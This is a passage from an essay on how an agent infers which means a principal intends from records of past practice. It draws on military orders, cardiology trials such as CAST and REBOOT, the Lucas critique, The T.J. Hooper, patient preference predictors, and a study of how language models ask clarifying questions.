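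The company commanders had served under their superiors for one week to 21 months, and the results showed no link between time served and success. With only 16 company commanders, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link, but the finding fits the medical evidence that familiarity helps less than people expect.

Company commanders who succeeded referred to the battalion's order and its statement of intent, while those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. Some of those who failed also stuck rigidly to their assigned task after events had made it obsolete, or delayed acting until they had more information. In some cases the two officers disagreed about the meaning of a term in army doctrine, although both had learned it in the same profession. A head and a finance director who have never discussed what "operating costs" includes have little reason to expect better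 agreement.

These officers had more evidence than a repertoire alone would give them. They shared training and doctrine, had a written statement of what their superior wanted, and had presented their own plans to that superior. A finance director who has only the words "10 per cent" and a record of 100 companies has much less evidence, so the experiment gives no direct estimate of how often he would be right. The reports also described situations in which the original plan was no longer a sufficient guide, and agreement would presumably have been higher in ordinary situations.

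It is also unclear how far 34 or 53 per cent exceeds guesswork. The officers could propose any action they liked, so a random guess would almost never have matched, and 53 per cent may be a greater achievement than 78.5 per cent on a question with two answers. A useful baseline would have been how often company commanders matched what other battalion commanders expected in the same situation. If they had done so as often as they matched their own superior, shared doctrine would explain their success. The percentages are also imprecise, because 32 episodes leave a typical sampling error of about 9 points, and probably more since the company commanders in each battalion answered to the same superior.

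### The missing test

No published study seems to have tested the inference directly. A direct test would record the means each principal intended when ordering a change in a total, then compare those means with what others in the same position had done. The medical comparisons concern a single named treatment, and Shattuck's officers worked from a written plan. Arcanjo and colleagues came close in one respect, since they checked a prior based on recorded choices against what new London travellers chose. But those travellers were choosing for themselves, not giving orders that someone else had to interpret.

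Researchers could run such a test with heads of companies who had just told their finance directors to save money. Before her finance director acted, each head would write down the means she had in mind, or that she had none, and seal the note. A head who had none in mind would later choose from a list, given the facts her finance director had at the time. Researchers would predict her answer from the record of comparable companies, excluding her own. Her finance director would also predict it, once before seeing that record and once after. If his second prediction were no better than his first, the record would have added nothing to what he already knew about her.

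The test would need many heads. If the most common means is right 40 per cent of the time, an estimate based on 50 heads would typically be off by about 7 points, as much as the improvement from using the head's words in the invented example. With 400 heads, the typical error falls to about 2.5 points.

Researchers should ask for probabilities as well as a single guess. A finance director who gives the freeze a 40 per cent chance will usually be wrong if he guesses it, but his probabilities are well calibrated if about 40 per cent of the means he gives that chance turn out to be the intended ones. Counting correct guesses would treat him the same as a colleague who was certain of the freeze every time.

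Asking the heads could affect the result. A head who had thought only of the number may come up with a means because the form has a space for one, and she would probably write down whatever is most familiar. That would make the trade record look more accurate than it is. Researchers could check for this by not asking some heads until their finance directors had proposed a means, then seeing whether those heads objected more often than the ones who had filled in the form.

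## What goes wrong when practice is outdated or circumstances have changed?

The finance director's 100 companies made their cuts over some twenty years, and the older entries can mislead him in two ways. Circumstances may have changed, so that similar heads would now choose a different means, or the same means would have different effects. He then needs a record from companies that faced today's conditions. Or circumstances may be similar, but people have since learned that the means never worked, or have found a better one. This problem is harder to handle because the head may favor the outdated practice herself, in which case he can predict exactly what she wants and still damage the company by doing it.

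### Old constraints and new means

Suppose that until 2020 a single foundry made the castings that every company in the trade needed, and it never gave discounts. Of the 100 companies on record as having cut costs, 60 did so in those years, and only six of them renegotiated supplier terms. Then a second foundry opened, and 24 of the 40 companies that have cut costs since then renegotiated. Across the full record, 30 per cent of companies renegotiated, but the rate was 60 per cent among those that could bargain with two foundries.

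The monopoly's effect on the early entries is harder to notice than the freezes that one group's headquarters imposed on its subsidiaries. The freezes stood out because other companies were free to choose, but the monopoly affected everybody, so none of the early entries looks odd. The finance director needs to know the history of the trade to see the effect. But if this head hasn't heard about the second foundry, the early entries may be the better guide to what she has in mind.

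A record of past practice also can't include means that didn't exist yet. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (Rossello, Barrabés and colleagues, 2026) explains that at the time of the first beta-blocker trials, doctors treating patients after a heart attack had no statins and could not yet reopen blocked arteries as they do now. In REBOOT, the recent trial the paper analyses, about nine in ten patients received a stent and nearly all went home with a statin. A count of what doctors did in 1980 to prevent second heart attacks would give stents and statins a probability of zero.

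The Good–Turing estimate doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the next case comes from the same population as the earlier ones. The chess games of 1951 could not show what players would do if the rules changed. When a new means appears, the finance director has to ask what heads wanted from the old ones, and whether the new one provides it at a lower cost or with less trouble.

### The same means with different effects

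Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, also show how a means can stay the same while its effects change. Early trials found that they greatly reduced deaths after a heart attack, and doctors have prescribed them routinely since the 1980s. Most of those trials followed patients for about a year at most, but doctors came to prescribe them for life.

The REBOOT trial randomly assigned patients in Spain and Italy to beta-blockers or no beta-blockers after an uncomplicated heart attack. The patients' hearts still pumped out more than 40 per cent of the blood in the main chamber with each beat. Rossello and colleagues counted deaths, further heart attacks and hospital admissions for heart failure among 8,438 of the patients. In the first year, 120 patients on beta-blockers and 118 of the others had one of these events. After the first year, the figures were 196 and 189.

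Not every trial agrees. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* compares REBOOT with a Danish and Norwegian trial of 5,574 patients, in which 14.2 per cent of those on beta-blockers had a bad outcome, compared with 16.3 per cent of the rest. That trial counted more kinds of outcome than REBOOT, including strokes and unplanned operations to reopen arteries. Jernberg (2026), in *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction*, cites two later analyses that pooled patients from several trials. They found a benefit for patients with an ejection fraction of 40 to 49 per cent, but none for those at 50 per cent or more. Jernberg, who worked on one of the trials that found no benefit, wants guidelines to stop recommending routine use in the second group.

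One explanation for the change, from Manesh Patel, president-elect of the American Heart Association, is that researchers first tested beta-blockers when techniques for opening arteries quickly were only just arriving (Howard, 2026, *After a heart attack, beta-blockers are often a lifelong medicine*). A drug that protected a badly damaged heart may add little once a stent has saved most of the muscle. But the early trials mixed patients with weak hearts and patients with strong ones, so the drugs may never have done much for patients with strong hearts. In that case, doctors' knowledge has changed more than their patients have. The new trials can't settle which explanation is right, because nobody can repeat them without modern treatment.

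### The Lucas critique

Beta-blockers did not cause the arrival of stents, but using a means can change its effects when other people respond to what an agent does. The economist Robert Lucas used this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to argue against the way economists were advising governments, an argument now known as the Lucas critique.

The economists used models of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

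Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ is government policy, εₜ is a random disturbance, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To compare policies, economists kept θ fixed and tried different values of x. Lucas objected that a new policy changes θ as well as x. He argued that θ sums up how people decide what to buy, produce and invest, and that those decisions depend on their expectations, including those about government policy.

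His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In his model, a producer sees the price of her own goods rise but can't tell whether all prices are rising or only hers. She takes the rise partly as a sign of demand for her goods, and produces more. Across the whole economy,

output = normal output + b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

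Suppose b is 0.5, so that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output 0.5 per cent above normal, and everyone expects prices to rise by 2 per cent a year. In a year when they rise by 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal. An economist with thirty years of such data would find a steady relationship between inflation and output, and might advise the government to aim for 4 per cent inflation every year. Once people expect 4 per cent, output returns to normal, but prices keep rising twice as fast as before.

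The number b isn't fixed either. In Lucas's model it equals

b = β × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where β is how readily producers respond to a better price, τ² is how much individual prices vary around the general level, and σ² is how unpredictable the general level is. If τ² and σ² are equal, the fraction is a half. If erratic policy makes σ² three times as large, it falls to a quarter, so a surprise of the same size has half the effect. Producers have learned that a higher price usually means only inflation.

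Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts, but denied that good forecasts showed the models could compare policies. Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s his argument explained. The argument still applies to the finance director's record. Suppose suppliers gave 5 per cent off when a customer unexpectedly asked for it. If he asks every January, they will start adding 5 per cent to their quotes in December. For something that used to cost 100, he then gets 5 per cent off 105 and pays 99.75, which saves him almost nothing. The record may correctly predict that the next head will go to her suppliers, but be wrong about what she will get from them.

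Heads respond to new conditions too. If Parliament doubled redundancy pay, fewer heads would choose layoffs, so the old frequencies would no longer predict even their choices.

The analogy with intentions has limits. Lucas was writing about how people's responses to a policy affect the link between a means and its result, as when governments weakened the Phillips curve by exploiting it. If the finance director consults a record on Tuesday, that doesn't change what the head had in mind on Monday. People who rely on a convention help to keep it going, so the regularity may even become stronger if the head knows that he consults the record. She can then leave "by a freeze" unsaid and rely on him to work it out.

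### One company and two thousand

A means can also be harmless when one company uses it but harmful when many do. Suppose a supplier has £300,000 in the bank and 200 customers who each owe it £10,000 a month. A customer that pays a month late improves its own cash position and hardly inconveniences the supplier. But if 40 customers pay late in the same month, the supplier is missing £400,000, which is more than it has in the bank. It can't pay its wages, and all 200 customers may lose their supplier.

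This differs from Lucas's case because nobody's expectations had to change for the supplier to run out of cash. The record would show that companies that paid late did well, which was true while few companies did so.

An adviser or a computer program that serves 2,000 companies is more likely to cause this problem than a finance director who serves one. The head of each company may want to pay late, but has pictured only one late payment. The adviser would then be right about each of them, but none of them has considered what happens if the adviser guesses the same for everyone, and they can't foresee it because only the adviser knows what the others were told. The adviser should therefore consider what the means would do at that scale, which no single entry in the record can show.

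### Tugs without radios

A practice can be out of date even if circumstances haven't changed. The standard legal example is *The T.J. Hooper*, the 1932 case about tugs without radios. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* reproduces much of the opinion for an economics course.

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing barges of coal from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on the 8th in fair weather. A gale blew up the next day, and two barges sank off the New Jersey coast. Four other tows had gone in to shelter. The first master did so because he had the morning weather report and a falling barometer, and the other three partly followed his example. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* received neither the morning report nor the evening one, which forecast stronger winds. Their crews had brought their own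 radios, but these didn't work, and the tugs' owner hadn't checked them. According to H2O's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary in an open-access casebook, the cargo owners offered evidence that the masters would have turned back if they had heard the reports.

Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs in the case unseaworthy for lacking them. A reliable set cost little and gave great protection, and he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices. He treated custom as good evidence of what was prudent but left the final decision to the courts.

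That passage goes further than the case needed. Hand added that there was no custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others didn't, so he did not have to overrule a settled practice. He was also judging an owner's care, not an agent's reading of an order. But if the owner had told a new manager to "get the barges to New York safely", a count of what other owners provided would have led the manager to expect, probably correctly, that this owner had not thought of buying radios. The one company that supplied them would have had very little weight in the manager's prior. New and better means are usually rare when they first appear in a record, and a prior based on frequency does not distinguish them from other rare entries.

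### Drugs that suppressed the extra heartbeats

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors who often had extra, early heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed these beats. Before anyone had tested whether suppressing them saved lives, about half of the 252 American cardiologists who answered a questionnaire were giving these patients antiarrhythmic drugs, often starting with beta-blockers.

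*Preliminary report* (1989) describes the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, which tested whether this helped. The trial recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six extra beats an hour, and felt few or no symptoms from them. Doctors first gave each patient up to three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) to find one that suppressed the extra beats. They found one for 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent. Only these patients went on to the main trial, in which half received the drug that had worked for them and half received a placebo.

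After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo, and the researchers stopped that part of the trial. In the final analysis, which Journal Watch summarises, the deaths were 63 of 755 and 26 of 743, or about five extra deaths for every 100 patients treated. If a doctor had followed this practice with 40 such patients, about two more of them would have died than if she had given them nothing.

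An agent can lower the number of extra heartbeats per hour while harming the patient. Torcetrapib likewise improved cholesterol levels while more patients died, but it was a new drug. Doctors were already using drugs like those in CAST, and that did not protect patients. A familiar treatment is safer than a new one only if somebody has measured its effect on the outcome that matters, and nobody had done so for these patients before CAST.

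Doctors had seen some of the harm. In *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats*, a survey of 65 university cardiologists, 98 per cent said they had patients whose arrhythmia got worse on such drugs. But a doctor who sees one patient get worse can't tell how many others the drug has saved. If three patients in 100 would have died anyway and a drug causes five more deaths, no doctor can say which of the eight deaths it caused.

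CAST then created a new constraint on what doctors prescribed. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* describes how they turned for decades to another class of drugs, which had toxic effects of its own. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines went beyond the evidence by warning against flecainide and its relatives in many kinds of heart disease that CAST had not studied. Fewer than four in ten CAST patients had undergone a procedure to restore the heart's blood supply, which would be unusual today. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* makes a similar argument. A lack of evidence that flecainide harms these other patients doesn't show that it is safe for them. But someone who counted current prescriptions would find few for flecainide, and could easily conclude that doctors prefer other drugs when they are actually following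 a warning.

### How often established practice fails a test

CAST is one of many trials in which a treatment already in use turned out to be no better than a simpler one, or than none. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, call this a medical reversal. They read all 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010, of which 1,344 concerned a medical practice. Most of these were about new practices, but 363 tested an established one. The results contradicted the established practice in 146 of the 363 articles (40 per cent), supported it in 138 (38 per cent), and were inconclusive in the rest.

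*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) extended the search to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* for 2003 to 2017, and to later years of the first journal. It covered only randomized trials, of which 3,017 tested a medical practice. Two reviewers read each article separately, and physicians checked every practice on the final list. The team found 415 apparent reversals and dropped 19 that a systematic review had refuted, leaving 396. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of these and were inconclusive about 109. No systematic review covered the other 78.

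A similar search of cancer journals, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals. The shares in the last column differ a good deal:

| Search | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, one journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues, three journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
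| Cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These figures don't measure the share of all medical practices that are useless, because researchers tend to test practices they already doubt, and editors may prefer surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices don't work. If researchers test 60 of those 100, but only 90 of the 900 that do work, then 60 of their 150 trials, or 40 per cent, will produce a reversal, even though only 10 per cent of the practices don't work. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if anyone regularly used it outside research, so some of the 396 were never the usual treatment.

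A doctor's record of past practice can go out of date without any reversal. In 756 of the articles that Prasad and colleagues read, a new practice did better than the existing standard. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* distinguishes such replacements from reversals. A replaced treatment helps patients, but less than another would, while a reversed one never helped them and may have harmed them. An agent who follows a replaced practice therefore still does some good, but one who follows a reversed practice would have done as well or better by doing less.

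Doctors are slow to drop either kind. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, warn that defenders of entrenched practices may misread or distort the evidence against them. A treatment can therefore remain common in the record for years after a trial has contradicted it. Company heads seldom have their practices tested in a comparable way, so a finance director may never learn which common practices in his field would fail such a test.

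### When the principal intends the outdated means

Suppose that in September 1989, a month after the CAST report, a senior cardiologist tells a junior doctor to get a patient's extra heartbeats under control. She trained with drugs like flecainide and hasn't seen the trial's results. The junior doctor knows what she and her colleagues have always prescribed, and correctly infers that she means flecainide. But he has read the report, and knows that the drug is more likely to kill the patient than to save him.

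Flecainide is the intended means, because she pictured it, but it will defeat her purpose, which is to keep the patient alive.

The junior has some reason to give the drug anyway. His senior is responsible for the patient, and she can't run a ward if her juniors replace her treatments because of something they have read. She may also know more than he does. If the patient has had a life-threatening arrhythmia, CAST doesn't apply, since it tested people with few or no symptoms. And the junior may be reading too much into one trial. Someone who read only REBOOT might stop beta-blockers for patients with an ejection fraction of 45 per cent, who seem to benefit from them.

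On the other side, she chose the drug only for what she thought it would do. He knows she was wrong about that, and she would presumably drop the drug if she knew what he knows. Dworkin's father accepts that his instruction about fairness covered a case he had misjudged. She could likewise say that an order to protect the patient never included a dangerous drug. The American army asks subordinates to reason this way when it gives them the purpose of an operation along with the plan.

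But the junior also has to infer her purpose, and an agent can define a purpose so broadly that it permits whatever he prefers. A finance director who decides that the head "really" wants a healthy company could use that to justify ignoring the 10 per cent altogether. The argument from purpose is strongest when the purpose is narrow and undisputed, as when the patient's life is at stake, and when the evidence is about the exact means she has in mind.

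If the junior can reach her, he can tell her about the trial and let her form a new intention knowing about it, so he doesn't have to choose between her intention and her purpose. This respects her authority better than silently giving the drug, which would leave her responsible for a decision she made in ignorance. If he silently withheld it, he would be making the decision for her. Telling her takes a few minutes and may cause some embarrassment. If she hears him out and still wants flecainide, he no longer has to infer what she intends, but he must decide whether he is willing to give it.

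When he can't reach her, withholding the drug is easier to defend than substituting one of his own choice. CAST compared the drugs with a placebo, so it supports withholding them from these patients but provides no evidence for any alternative he might try. He can also start the drug tomorrow if she insists. A finance director who learns that a usual way of saving money has ruined other companies can likewise hold off until the head is back. How much delay and trouble a question is worth depends on the stakes and on how sure the agent is.

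### Signs that a record is out of date

An agent can check the dates in his record first. What matters is when the people in it made their choices, which may be years before anyone published them. The economic forecasters whom Lucas described rarely used data from before 1947, and gave distant years little weight. The finance director could similarly halve a company's weight for every five years of its age. If the 60 early companies are on average ten years older than the 40 later ones, each counts for about a quarter, and the share that renegotiated becomes

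(24 + 6/4) / (40 + 60/4) ≈ 46 per cent

That figure is closer to the later companies' 60 per cent than 30 per cent is, but still well below it. Gradual discounting works when circumstances change gradually, but if the finance director knows the year the second foundry opened, he should divide the record at that year instead. A practice's age alone is also weak evidence that it is outdated, since some old practices are still the best available.

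A recent change in a guideline or a law is a stronger sign, because it has a date and usually comes with reasons. In 2023, according to Howard, an American guideline on chronic coronary disease stopped recommending long-term beta-blockers for patients who had not had a heart attack in the past year. A junior doctor whose record ends in 2022 should notice that. The absence of a change is much weaker evidence that a practice is still sound. Rossello and colleagues explain that the 2025 American guideline on acute cases kept its advice to start beta-blockers because only one large modern trial had reported by then. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* found 11 outright reversals across 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019. That count excludes advice that a society had replaced with something new, so guidelines changed more often than it suggests. Even so, an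 agent may wait a long time for a guideline to withdraw its advice.

Newer members of the reference class may also choose differently from older ones. Suppose that 3 of the 25 most recently appointed heads used layoffs, or 12 per cent, compared with 17 of the other 75, or 23 per cent. The newer heads may have learned something on their courses that the older ones haven't. But the gap of 11 points could easily be chance, since the typical sampling error with so few cases is about 8 points. New heads may also lack the standing to push layoffs through. The finance director can look for long-serving heads who used layoffs years ago and have since switched to something else. They haven't lost their standing, so new knowledge or new conditions are likelier explanations for the switch.

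If the difference is real, he should keep the two groups separate instead of averaging them. A head who learned her trade thirty years ago probably has in mind what the older group did. If the newer group chose differently because they knew more, she might want what they chose once he has told her what they know.

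## What if the principal is unlike others in the position?

Even a current record of the right people can mislead an agent about a principal who wants something different from the rest. Suppose an unconscious woman arrives at a hospital after a car crash and has lost a lot of blood. Nearly everyone in her position would want a transfusion, so a doctor who relied on past cases would give her one at once. But she is a Jehovah's Witness, whose Christian denomination teaches that the Bible forbids transfusions, and she carries a card on which she refuses blood in all circumstances. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), which arose from similar facts, Ontario's Court of Appeal held a doctor liable for ignoring such a card, although he had thought the transfusion was necessary to save his patient's life.

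Lincoln Electric, an Ohio welding equipment maker, has long had a policy of not laying off its established American employees when orders fall. It has shortened their hours or moved them to other jobs instead. Most companies in its industry lay people off in a recession, so an agent who knew only the usual practice would misread an order from Lincoln's managers to lower costs as permission for layoffs.

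In both cases the agent can find out by looking in the purse or reading the policy. His task is harder when his only evidence is a few past choices in which the principal differed from other people.

### Weighing her own record against the class

Of the finance director's 100 companies, 20 laid people off. Suppose that this head has been through six earlier rounds of cost cutting and has never used layoffs. The class suggests a 20 per cent chance that she intends them now, while her own record suggests zero. The finance director can combine the two as he combined the family firms with the one-employer towns, by counting the class as k extra cases of her own:

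estimate = (k × class share + own count) / (k + own cases)

If k is 10, the estimate is (10 × 0.20 + 0)/(10 + 6), or 12.5 per cent. If k is 2, it is (2 × 0.20 + 0)/(2 + 6), or 5 per cent. Insurers use the same method to weigh a customer's own claims against those of similar customers.

The right k depends on how alike the heads are. Each has her own long-run rate of layoffs, the share of her cost rounds in which she would use them. If these rates average p across the class and have a standard deviation of s, then

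k = p(1 − p)/s² − 1

If the average rate is 20 per cent, k is about 10 when the rates have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and about 2 when the standard deviation is 23 points. k is large in a uniform class because the other heads are good evidence about this one.

The finance director can't work out s if each head appears in his record only once. He would find about 20 layoffs in 100 companies if every head used layoffs in one round out of five, but also if 20 heads always used them and the other 80 never did. He would learn nothing new about her from her six rounds in the first case, while in the second he could learn from a single round whether she always or never uses layoffs. To distinguish the two cases, he needs to follow the same heads over several rounds, as Bertrand and Schoar followed managers from one company to another.

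He also has to decide which of her six rounds to count. If three of them were cuts of 2 per cent, she could probably have managed those without layoffs whether or not she objected to layoffs. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, describes the same difficulty for patient preference predictors. Their designers must choose which facts to include and how to weigh them, and more than one answer may be reasonable. Two careful finance directors could likewise arrive at 5 and 12.5 per cent without either making a mistake.

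Her own record can also go out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care unpredictably. A head who refused layoffs six times in her thirties may not refuse them at sixty.

### Why a short record hurts unusual principals most

If a head's true rate of layoffs is t, the estimate after n rounds will be too high, on average, by

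k × (class share − t) / (k + n)

For a head whose rate equals the class share, this is zero even before her first round. The further she is from the class, the larger the error, and only a longer record of her own reduces it. Suppose that heads in some trade use layoffs in 80 per cent of their cost rounds, but one head never would. These are the finance director's estimates of the chance that she intends layoffs:

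| Her earlier rounds, all without layoffs | Estimate if k = 10 | Estimate if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 53% |
| 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 27% | 7% |

With k at 10, he would still think she was as likely as not to choose layoffs after she had avoided them six times. A large k is right for most heads in a uniform class, but it also makes him slow to recognise the exception. An adviser who served hundreds of such heads could score well on average without noticing that his worst mistakes concerned the same few people.

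The formula works poorly for heads who follow a rule. Suppose that five heads in every 100 refuse layoffs on principle, and that each of the other 95 uses them in 80 per cent of her rounds. The class share is then 76 per cent, and the spread between heads makes k equal to 5. After three rounds without layoffs, the formula gives a 47.5 per cent chance that a head intends them now. But only one ordinary head in 125 would go three rounds without layoffs, so by Bayes' rule this head has an 87 per cent chance of being one who refuses. The chance that she intends layoffs is therefore about 11 per cent. If the finance director knows that his trade includes a few people with a firm rule, he should treat them as a separate group instead of averaging them in.

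A statement can outweigh any number of past cases. If the Jehovah's Witness has never needed blood before, her own record is empty and the formula returns the class share. Her card is evidence that she doesn't want a transfusion, rather than another case to count, because hardly anyone who wanted one would carry it.

These calculations assume that the class record includes unusual people, but it may not. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, reports limits to prediction for patients whose wishes are "atypical" for their age or gender, or who are poorly represented in the data. If such people are missing, the class looks more uniform than it is. An agent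 who estimates k from that record will overestimate it, and will be most confident in the class when the principal is someone the record omits.

### How principals and agents find each other

The principal who gives an agent an order is rarely a random member of the class. Suppose 10 per cent of heads strongly dislike layoffs, and this finance director is known for saving money without them. Perhaps 30 per cent of the heads who dislike layoffs would hire him, but only 5 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 heads, 30 who dislike layoffs and 45 who don't would hire him. Before he knows anything else about his employer, he should put the chance that she dislikes layoffs at 30 in 75, or 40 per cent, instead of 10 per cent.

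The order itself can also set her apart. Most companies in the record may have cut costs because they were losing money, while hers has just had its best year. Few heads would order a 10 per cent cut after such a year. Her reason for doing so, such as a plan to sell the company or a fear that the good times will end, may also affect which means she wants.

A vague order can be a sign that the principal wants something unusual. Suppose that 80 of 100 company heads want layoffs, and 60 of those 80 say so outright. The other 20 say only "cut costs", and so do all 20 heads who want something else. Of the 40 heads who leave the means open, then, half want layoffs. A finance director who received this vague order and used the full record would put the chance that his company's head wants layoffs at 80 per cent, because he would be counting 60 companies whose agents had nothing to infer.

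This is the reverse of Grice's reasoning, in which people leave the usual means unsaid. Heads may name layoffs because lawyers have to be involved, or avoid the word because it is unpleasant. The finance director can find out which they do only by comparing what heads in his trade said with what they turned out to want.

Selection can also make principals more typical. People with unusual wishes about medical treatment have the strongest reason to write them down, so patients without written instructions may be closer to the average than the public is. But some people leave no instructions for other reasons. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, and attributes this to historical mistrust and cultural differences.

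### A speaker who breaks the pattern

An agent may discover that a principal is unusual only by getting her orders wrong. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models learn from such mistakes. The models had to build structures from coloured blocks, following written instructions that sometimes left out a colour or number. If someone describes a blue stack and then says "stack three blocks", listeners normally assume the new blocks are blue too.

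One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, left out details only when that kind of assumption was correct. The other, Literal Lisa, left them out just as often, but the assumption was correct for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. Each speaker also gave eight complete ones. After every attempt, the builder learned what the speaker had wanted.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. When instructions were complete, they were almost always right and equally confident with both speakers. When instructions were incomplete, they were less confident with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. People who had done the same task in an earlier study distinguished more sharply between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions than any of the models.

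In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. With Pia, a builder who made the usual assumption would earn the full 10. With Lisa's incomplete instructions, the same builder would lose 3.3 points on average, whereas one who asked first would gain 5. The best policy was therefore to ask Lisa about all 12 and Pia about none. These are the average numbers of questions the models asked in 20 instructions from each speaker:

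| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models adjusted its questions much to the speaker. GPT was less confident with Lisa but didn't ask her any questions. Gemini and Claude did better by asking often, but they wasted points on questions to Pia, whose meaning they could have inferred. By the weighting formula with k at 10, an agent that began certain of the usual assumption should have found questions worthwhile after about six of Lisa's incomplete instructions.

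People did adjust. In the earlier study, half of the participants (40 people) asked at least one question. They asked questions about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's, although nobody answered them. The comparison is loose, because people lost no points for asking and these percentages leave out the half who never asked.

When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, all three said that Pia was easier to follow, but they wrongly explained this by saying that Lisa left out more information. They had noticed that Lisa was difficult without working out why. Gemini also stayed wary of Pia after working with Lisa, while few people did. An agent who has just left an unusual principal can likewise be too wary of a typical one.

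The models all date from 2025, so newer ones may adjust better, and the instructions were much simpler than an order to cut costs. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can have less confidence in a speaker without treating her orders differently.

### Predicting one person from a group

Some philosophers object to inferring what a person wants from what similar people want, even when the inference is likely to be right. They have mostly argued about patient preference predictors. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares these tools with a puzzle from legal scholarship. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in town, but a somewhat reliable witness says this one belonged to its competitor. Jane's case looks more likely than not to be true, yet most American courts would reject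 it without some evidence about this particular bus.

Sharadin then imagines a practice that nobody recommends, in which a hospital gives a patient a kind of palliative care that she refused in detailed written instructions. The hospital does this because 99.94 per cent of people with her characteristics want that care and she may have been mistaken about her wishes. Sharadin argues that she can't simply complain that she is less likely to get the care she wants, since we can always choose figures that make the hospital's guess more likely to be right than her instructions. Yet he feels, at least in some moods, that she has a real complaint.

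Of 10,000 such patients, six would not want the care. If one in 100 of the others refused it in writing by mistake, there would be about 100 mistaken refusals and only six genuine ones, so the hospital would usually be right to ignore them. But people seldom write detailed instructions that are the opposite of what they want. If only one in 100,000 did so, about 98 per cent of the refusals would be genuine. A hospital that wants only to be accurate therefore needs to know how often people in the group write such refusals by mistake, as well as how strongly the group prefers the care.

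Sharadin considers two explanations of the complaint. The first is that the hospital violates the patient's autonomy by treating her preferences as if her age, sex and education had determined them, when she formed them for her own reasons. The second is that the hospital only seems to do this. Sharadin compares the hospital to a guest who brings his host wine instead of beer because she listens to National Public Radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine. If the guest gives only that reason, she may think he is denying that her taste is her own. She has little reason to be offended if he explains that he wanted to bring something she would like and used the only clue he had.

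Sharadin leans towards the second explanation but doesn't argue that it is correct. He concludes only that anyone troubled by the bus case should be troubled by preference predictors too.

Defenders of predictors can add that a fact may be evidence of a preference without being a reason for it. A patient's birthplace may help predict whether she wants aggressive treatment, even if she would never cite it as her reason. And when an unconscious patient has no relatives and has left no instructions, a decision made without using the group's preferences may be little better than a coin toss.

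These replies work less well if the person objects to the method itself. Mainz (2022), in *The Patient preference predictor and the objection from higher-order preferences*, accepts that others have answered several objections based on autonomy, but thinks higher-order preferences are another reason against predictors, though perhaps not a decisive one. A higher-order preference is a preference about one's preferences, including how others infer them. The head of the company might not mind if the finance director inferred her wishes from how she ran her last company, but resent it if he inferred them from her age.

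The objection is strongest where a prediction would displace a decision the person has already made. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that a patient's written instructions are "performative, not merely evidentiary". By writing them, she makes a decision as well as revealing what she would probably choose. The patient in Sharadin's hospital can therefore complain that the staff treated her decision as one more piece of evidence. The Jehovah's Witness could make the same complaint about a transfusion, and Lincoln Electric's managers could make it about an agent who discounted their policy because most manufacturers had none.

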